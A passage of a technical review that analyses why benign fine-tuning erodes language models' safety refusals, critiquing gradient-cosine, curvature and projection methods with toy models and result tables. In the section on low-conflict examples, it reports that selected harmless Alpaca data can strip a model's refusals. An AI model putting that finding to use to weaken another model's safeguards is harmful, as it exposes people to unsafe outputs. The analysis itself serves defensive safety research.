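Most of the protection therefore came from freezing safety-sensitive weights in either set of coordinates. The advantage of the new coordinates may be mostly noise. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the rows of the new matrices and flipped some of their signs, the success rate rose from 6.9% to 8.4%, most of the way back to 9.2%. It should not have changed, because the method would freeze the same coefficients under new labels. Freezing a random 10% of weights would better test whether the safety gradient identifies the right weights to freeze.

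A cosine can also guide repairs after fine-tuning. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, trained one LoRA adapter on a task and another on safety examples, then blended the safety adapter into the layers that appeared to have moved away from safe behaviour. To find those layers, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment update $V$. For each layer's task update $\Delta W$, they computed

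$$\cos\left(\Delta W,\; V V^\top \Delta W\right)$$

and repaired the layer if this was below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8. They compared this rule with one based on Euclidean distance, which also depends on how far the weights moved. DirectHarm is a set of harmful requests, so lower is better:

| Model | Rule for choosing layers | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Unsafe answers on DirectHarm (%) |
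|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | 78.2 | 28.3 |
| | Euclidean distance | 42.1 | 17.4 |
| | Cosine | 78.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | No repair | 70.1 | 25.3 |
| | Euclidean distance | 45.3 | 15.8 |
| | Cosine | 72.9 | 8.2 |

The cosine was clearly the better rule here, but distance was a weak baseline. Repair by distance left both models worse at mathematics than before any fine-tuning (73.8% for Llama and 58.4% for Qwen), so the repair itself seems to have damaged them. Repairing the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a fairer comparison.

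Like subspace overlap, this cosine can't detect conflict in the sense of opposite directions, because the inner product in its numerator, $\|V^\top \Delta W\|_F^2$, is never negative.

The repair also adds safety training. SafeLoRA, an earlier method that inspired this rule, projects task updates onto the alignment directions without using a safety adapter. On the same Llama model, SafeLoRA reduced unsafe answers from 28.3% to 15.1%, while Djuhera and colleagues reduced them to 8.8%. Mixing safety examples into the original fine-tuning data, without projection or layer selection, reduced them to 12.5%.

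## Why can safety degrade when the gradients show no conflict?

A gradient cosine describes only one point in a fine-tuning run that may last thousands of steps. It is least informative at the start, when a forecast would be most useful, because a well-aligned model has a very small safety gradient. Safety can still degrade from there because of the curvature of the safety loss, which the cosine doesn't measure.

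### The vanishing safety gradient

The better a model has learned a refusal, the smaller the gradient that refusal produces. If the model gives the next word of a refusal a probability of $p$, the loss on that word is $-\log p$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the word's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $-(1-p)$, which is -0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 but only -0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

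Once a model reliably refuses harmful requests, the remaining safety gradient may have little to do with refusing. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request, starting half of its refusals with "Sorry" and half with "I". Training on a "Sorry" refusal makes "Sorry" more likely, and training on an "I" refusal has the opposite effect, so the two gradients cancel over many examples. A calibration set with only one refusal still gives a clear gradient, but the sign of its cosine with the utility gradient depends on which wording that refusal uses.

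A fixed refusal text, such as the one Zhang and colleagues use in their projection method, avoids this exact cancellation because the model would probably have used other words. But much of the gradient may then point towards that particular wording.

### The term that the cosine omits

If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the safety loss changes by approximately

$$L_s(\theta + \Delta) - L_s(\theta) \approx \langle g_s, \Delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_s\, \Delta$$

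where $H_s$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the safety loss's second derivatives. The first term is the one behind the gradient cosine. At a minimum of the safety loss it is zero, and the second term can't be negative. To this order, every movement of the weights then either leaves the safety loss unchanged or raises it.

When the calibration refusals come from the model itself, the expected safety gradient is zero and the expected Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix $F$, which is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for one refusal. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the second-order term in the safety loss is half the average of $\langle g_i, \Delta \rangle^2$. For example, if two refusals have gradients $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$ and the weights change by $(0.1, 0.2)$, the inner products are 0.6 and -0.6. Their average is zero, but the average of their squares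 is 0.36, so the second-order term raises the safety loss by 0.18.

Like the KL loss, this quantity also counts harmless rewording, such as a switch from "Sorry" to "I".

### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, with utility loss $-ax + bxy$ and safety loss $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. Both weights start at zero, where the safety gradient is $(0, 0)$ and the utility gradient is $(-a, 0)$. The first step therefore raises $x$ and does not change the safety loss.

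But the utility loss's derivative with respect to $y$ is $bx$, which is no longer zero once $x$ has grown. If $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, and the steps are small, then early in training

$$x \approx at, \qquad y \approx -\frac{abt^2}{2}, \qquad L_s \approx \frac{c\,a^2b^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by 16. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 100$, the values are:

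| Training time $t$ | $y$ | Safety loss | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.1 | -0.005 | 0.001 | -0.10 |
| 0.2 | -0.020 | 0.020 | -0.19 |
| 0.4 | -0.081 | 0.329 | -0.36 |

The gradients do conflict, but only later in training. With very small gradient steps, the safety loss can rise only while the inner product of the safety and utility gradients is negative, though larger steps and Adam can break this rule. So when a study reports that safety degraded without gradient conflict, it usually means there was no conflict when the gradients were measured.

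### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

Springer and colleagues built a general theory of this effect. They start from the observation that harmless fine-tuning often damages safety, even though moving the weights in a random direction would hardly change it. Only a tiny share of a random movement would lie along the small set of safety-sensitive directions.

They assume that the model starts out exactly optimal for safety, though an appendix relaxes this. They then set three conditions:

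- a few directions hold nearly all of the Fisher matrix's curvature;
- the first utility gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions;
- the utility loss's curvature turns the path towards them, at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

Formally, the third condition is $\|F^{1/2} P H_u g_u\| \ge \gamma$, where $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions and $H_u$ is the Hessian of the utility loss. In the two-weight example, the sensitive direction is $y$, $H_u g_u$ is $(0, -ab)$, and $\gamma$ is $ab\sqrt{c}$. The safety loss is then $\gamma^2 t^4/8$, as their quartic law gives. They conclude that orthogonality to the safety directions is unstable and that degradation under these conditions is "structurally inevitable".

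The first part is right, but inevitability does not follow. Their proof subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so it doesn't establish quartic growth. We can also construct a case where the law fails. Change the safety loss in the example to

$$L_s = \frac{c}{2}\left(y + \frac{b}{2a}x^2\right)^2$$

This safety loss has the same gradient and second derivatives at the starting point as the previous one, so all three conditions still hold with the same $\gamma$. But the safe region is a curved valley, and the training path curves along with it. At $t = 0.4$ the safety loss is 0.0005 instead of 0.329, and it grows with the eighth power of time. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the safety directions to rotate and add the condition that the coupling must outweigh the rotation. This example doesn't meet that condition, and nobody seems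 to have tested whether real models do.

Fourth-power growth in the safety loss also requires the first utility gradient to be exactly orthogonal to $y$. If the gradient has a small component $q$ along $y$, that component alone adds about $\tfrac{c}{2}q^2t^2$ to the safety loss, which exceeds the quartic term until $t$ reaches $2q/(ab)$. The starting cosine doesn't predict this damage either, because the safety gradient is still zero at that point.

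Adam also changes how fast the safety loss grows, because it rescales gradients so that even a tiny derivative for $y$ can move $y$ by nearly a full learning rate per step. The loss then grows roughly quadratically. In the original example, ten steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 give a safety loss of 0.001, while ten steps of Adam give about 0.33.

### What the experiments test

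The experiments in the same paper test whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank and whether a related score tracks harm, but they don't measure $\gamma$ or check for quartic growth. The paper computes the Fisher matrices from gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 random coordinates. A matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100, so some of the low rank would appear with any 100 answers. Fast eigenvalue decay within those 100 directions would still be informative, but linking it to safety would require a comparison with 100 mathematics answers.

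The score, which they call the Overlap Score, is $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ for a finished weight update. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a judge model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
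| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the bad advice and harmful answers than for ordinary data. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The paper states that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA results for Llama are very slightly below the value before fine-tuning.

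The selected Alpaca examples contain nothing harmful. An earlier study chose them with a first-order measure, the similarity of their gradients to those of harmful data on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Full fine-tuning on these examples made Llama-3.2-3B much more harmful than full fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples did, yet the curvature-weighted Overlap Score did not clearly separate them from benign data. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random compression or the diversity of Alpaca may be responsible.

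The score also quadruples when an update doubles in size. Some of its success could therefore come from measuring how far the weights moved. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would show how much of that success depends on direction.

### What remains after projection

If curvature turns the training path towards the safety directions, a projection fixed at the start will eventually fail, but one that follows the current gradient can preserve safety much better. In the two-weight example, $y$ first moves on the second step, by $-abh^2$ for steps of size $h$. The safety gradient then becomes nonzero and the inner product is negative, so projection blocks all further movement in $y$. With $h = 0.01$, the safety loss stays at 0.0000005. This fits what Sun and colleagues found: their method, OGPSA, lost its benefit when it kept using the directions from the start of training.

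Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for their method, SPF. Let $K$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the safety loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\tilde g_u$ the utility gradient after projection. A single step then raises the safety loss by at most

$$\frac{K\eta^2}{2}\,\|\tilde g_u\|^2$$

Removing the first-order term still leaves a second-order remainder. Over a whole training run, the expected rise in the safety loss is at most $K\eta$ times the fall in the utility loss, plus a term for minibatch noise. A smaller learning rate therefore reduces this rise for a given gain in utility.

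The bound assumes an ideal projection that removes the safety gradient completely. SPF removes only the leading directions. In Llama, the top ten leave out 15% of the safety gradient's energy, which corresponds to 39% of its length, so a first-order term can also remain.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00002. If a gradient has length 1, a plain step at this rate has length 0.00002. AdamW can move every weight by about 0.00002, which for eight billion weights gives a step of length 1.8. The bound depends on the squared length of the step, so it would be about eight billion times larger for the AdamW step. The bound therefore doesn't explain SPF's good results.

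### Damage from low-conflict examples

The main evidence that safety can collapse without unusually conflicting data comes from the experiment in which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 low-conflict or random Alpaca examples. Each run took five passes, or 25 steps. The table adds the results for two versions of the model with extra safety training. It shows the percentage of harmful requests answered unsafely, and the first ranking is the one based on the cosine with harmful data:

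| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

These results support the view that conflicting outliers are not necessary for the collapse. By the first ranking, low-conflict examples still did 65–86% as much damage as random ones. The table has no high-conflict examples, so the claim that conflicting outliers are sufficient to cause the collapse rests on earlier research. A version of the model trained with DPO was no safer, going from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples.

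However, the rankings were computed before fine-tuning, and the two-weight example shows how training examples with no initial conflict can develop it within a few steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on an initial ranking, but it doesn't rule out conflict later in the run. Recomputing the cosine at each of the 25 steps would show whether any developed.

Guo and colleagues propose a different explanation based on curvature. For each weight matrix, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures curvature in the steepest direction. They measured safety curvature on 100 refusals and utility curvature on 100 questions from SciQ, a science test. Safety training had lowered safety curvature about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down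 projection, the matrix that produces the output of a feed-forward (MLP) block. Utility curvature there rose only 1.2-fold. They infer that the late MLP layers route harmful requests to refusals, and that fine-tuning makes this route fragile.

The rise could instead result from the lost refusals. The Fisher matrix was computed on fixed refusal texts, so it depends directly on the probability the model assigns to them. For a refusal that depends on one word with probability $p$, this matrix gives $(1-p)^2$, while the true curvature with respect to the word's score is $p(1-p)$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the first rises 100-fold and the second only 9-fold. The 100 refusals also came from the dataset used for safety training, so the aligned model should have assigned them very high probability. This doesn't explain why the curvature kept falling in the middle layers. Computing the Fisher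 matrix on refusals sampled from each model would distinguish the two explanations.

In another experiment, copying the last layer's activations at the first answer position from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But almost nothing happens between the last layer and the choice of word, so copying that layer's output would restore the preference no matter where in the model the damage had occurred.

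The recovery results fit the second-order explanation better. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. In the two-weight example, moving $y$ away from zero produces a strong safety gradient back toward zero, so a few safety steps would undo the damage.

They also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. After 100 Alpaca examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 75.4% to 63.3% in Llama and from 63.6% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 5,000, it made little difference for Llama (71.2% without it, 68.5% with it) and was slightly worse for Qwen (57.9% without it, 60.3% with it). ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss, not the safety loss, and it also preserved more general knowledge, so it may have protected safety simply by changing the model less.

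### Can the safety landscape keep its shape?

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning mostly preserves the curvature related to harmful content. They moved the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions and computed the loss at each point of a 20 × 20 grid. They repeated this after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and compared the curvature of the two surfaces:

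$$\text{structural difference} = (1 - |\text{correlation}|) \times 100\%$$

The difference was 12.79% for harmful content and 71.98% for general instructions. The paper infers that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact but moves it to less influential regions of the weights.

A correlation ignores scale, so if curvature rose 11-fold everywhere on the grid, the structural difference would still be zero. The result is compatible with the sharp increase that Guo and colleagues found. Because the measure takes the correlation's absolute value, it would also count an upside-down surface as perfectly preserved. The grid covers only two directions out of billions, with losses computed on 32 examples.

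It is also unclear whether this loss measures safety at all. Bach and colleagues describe the harmful dataset as 330 instructions and define the loss over the whole input text. If they computed it on the instructions alone, it measures how well the model predicts the text of a harmful instruction, not whether the model refuses it.

The models became less safe even though the shape was preserved. After LoRA training on Dolly, harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0% to 24.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. A low structural difference therefore doesn't show that a model has stayed safe.

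### What curvature costs and whether it predicts better

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it. For their repair method, Bach and colleagues estimated curvature only for the LoRA weights, using about ten pairs of gradient changes. This took about seven minutes per iteration on one H100, and they ran three iterations. The repair lowered harmful responses in Llama-3.1-8B from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best alternative. But they compared it with a first-order version only by plotting the two optimisation paths, so the safety benefit of including curvature is unknown.

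Springer and colleagues call second-order analysis computationally prohibitive, but estimating their $\gamma$ should take much less computation because it requires only the product $H_u g_u$, not the whole Hessian. We can approximate the product by computing the utility gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance moved. If $v$ is the result, $\gamma^2$ is approximately the average squared inner product between $v$ and the gradients of individual refusals. With 100 refusals, this takes roughly a hundred extra gradient computations. Rounding errors and noise from small batches could still make the estimate unreliable.

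Research on influence functions offers some indirect evidence on whether curvature improves predictions. These functions estimate how much a training example changed a model's loss on another example, using the gradients of both examples and the inverse of the Hessian. *Steering by Influence* describes the inverse as the most computationally demanding part, and *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious whether more accurate approximations improve the estimates. Without the inverse, the calculation reduces to gradient similarity, which *Under the Influence* (2026) found to take by far the least computation of the options.

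Reddy and colleagues left out the curvature correction because they only needed to rank examples. Their filter processed the whole Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. But *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that gradient similarity worked well for finding helpful training examples but failed to find detrimental ones. It speculates that the loss is more sharply curved around the detrimental examples. "Detrimental" there means bad for the model's performance, which need not involve safety.

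These results don't carry over directly to the Overlap Score, because influence functions divide by curvature while the score multiplies by it. Flat directions matter for influence because training can move the weights far along them, whereas steep directions matter for damage because even a small movement along them can raise the loss a lot. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) finds that keeping only high-curvature directions makes influence estimates worse, which doesn't contradict the idea that those directions are the dangerous ones for safety.

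Repeating a first-order measurement during training is simpler than measuring curvature. SPF computes a new safety gradient at every step, which, together with projection, raised the training time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours. Summing the inner products between the safety gradient and the optimiser's actual steps would closely track the rise in safety loss if the steps were small, but the sum is available only as training proceeds. Measuring curvature would be worth the extra compute if it could predict the damage before training, but nobody seems to have compared such a prediction with the initial cosine across a range of harmless datasets.
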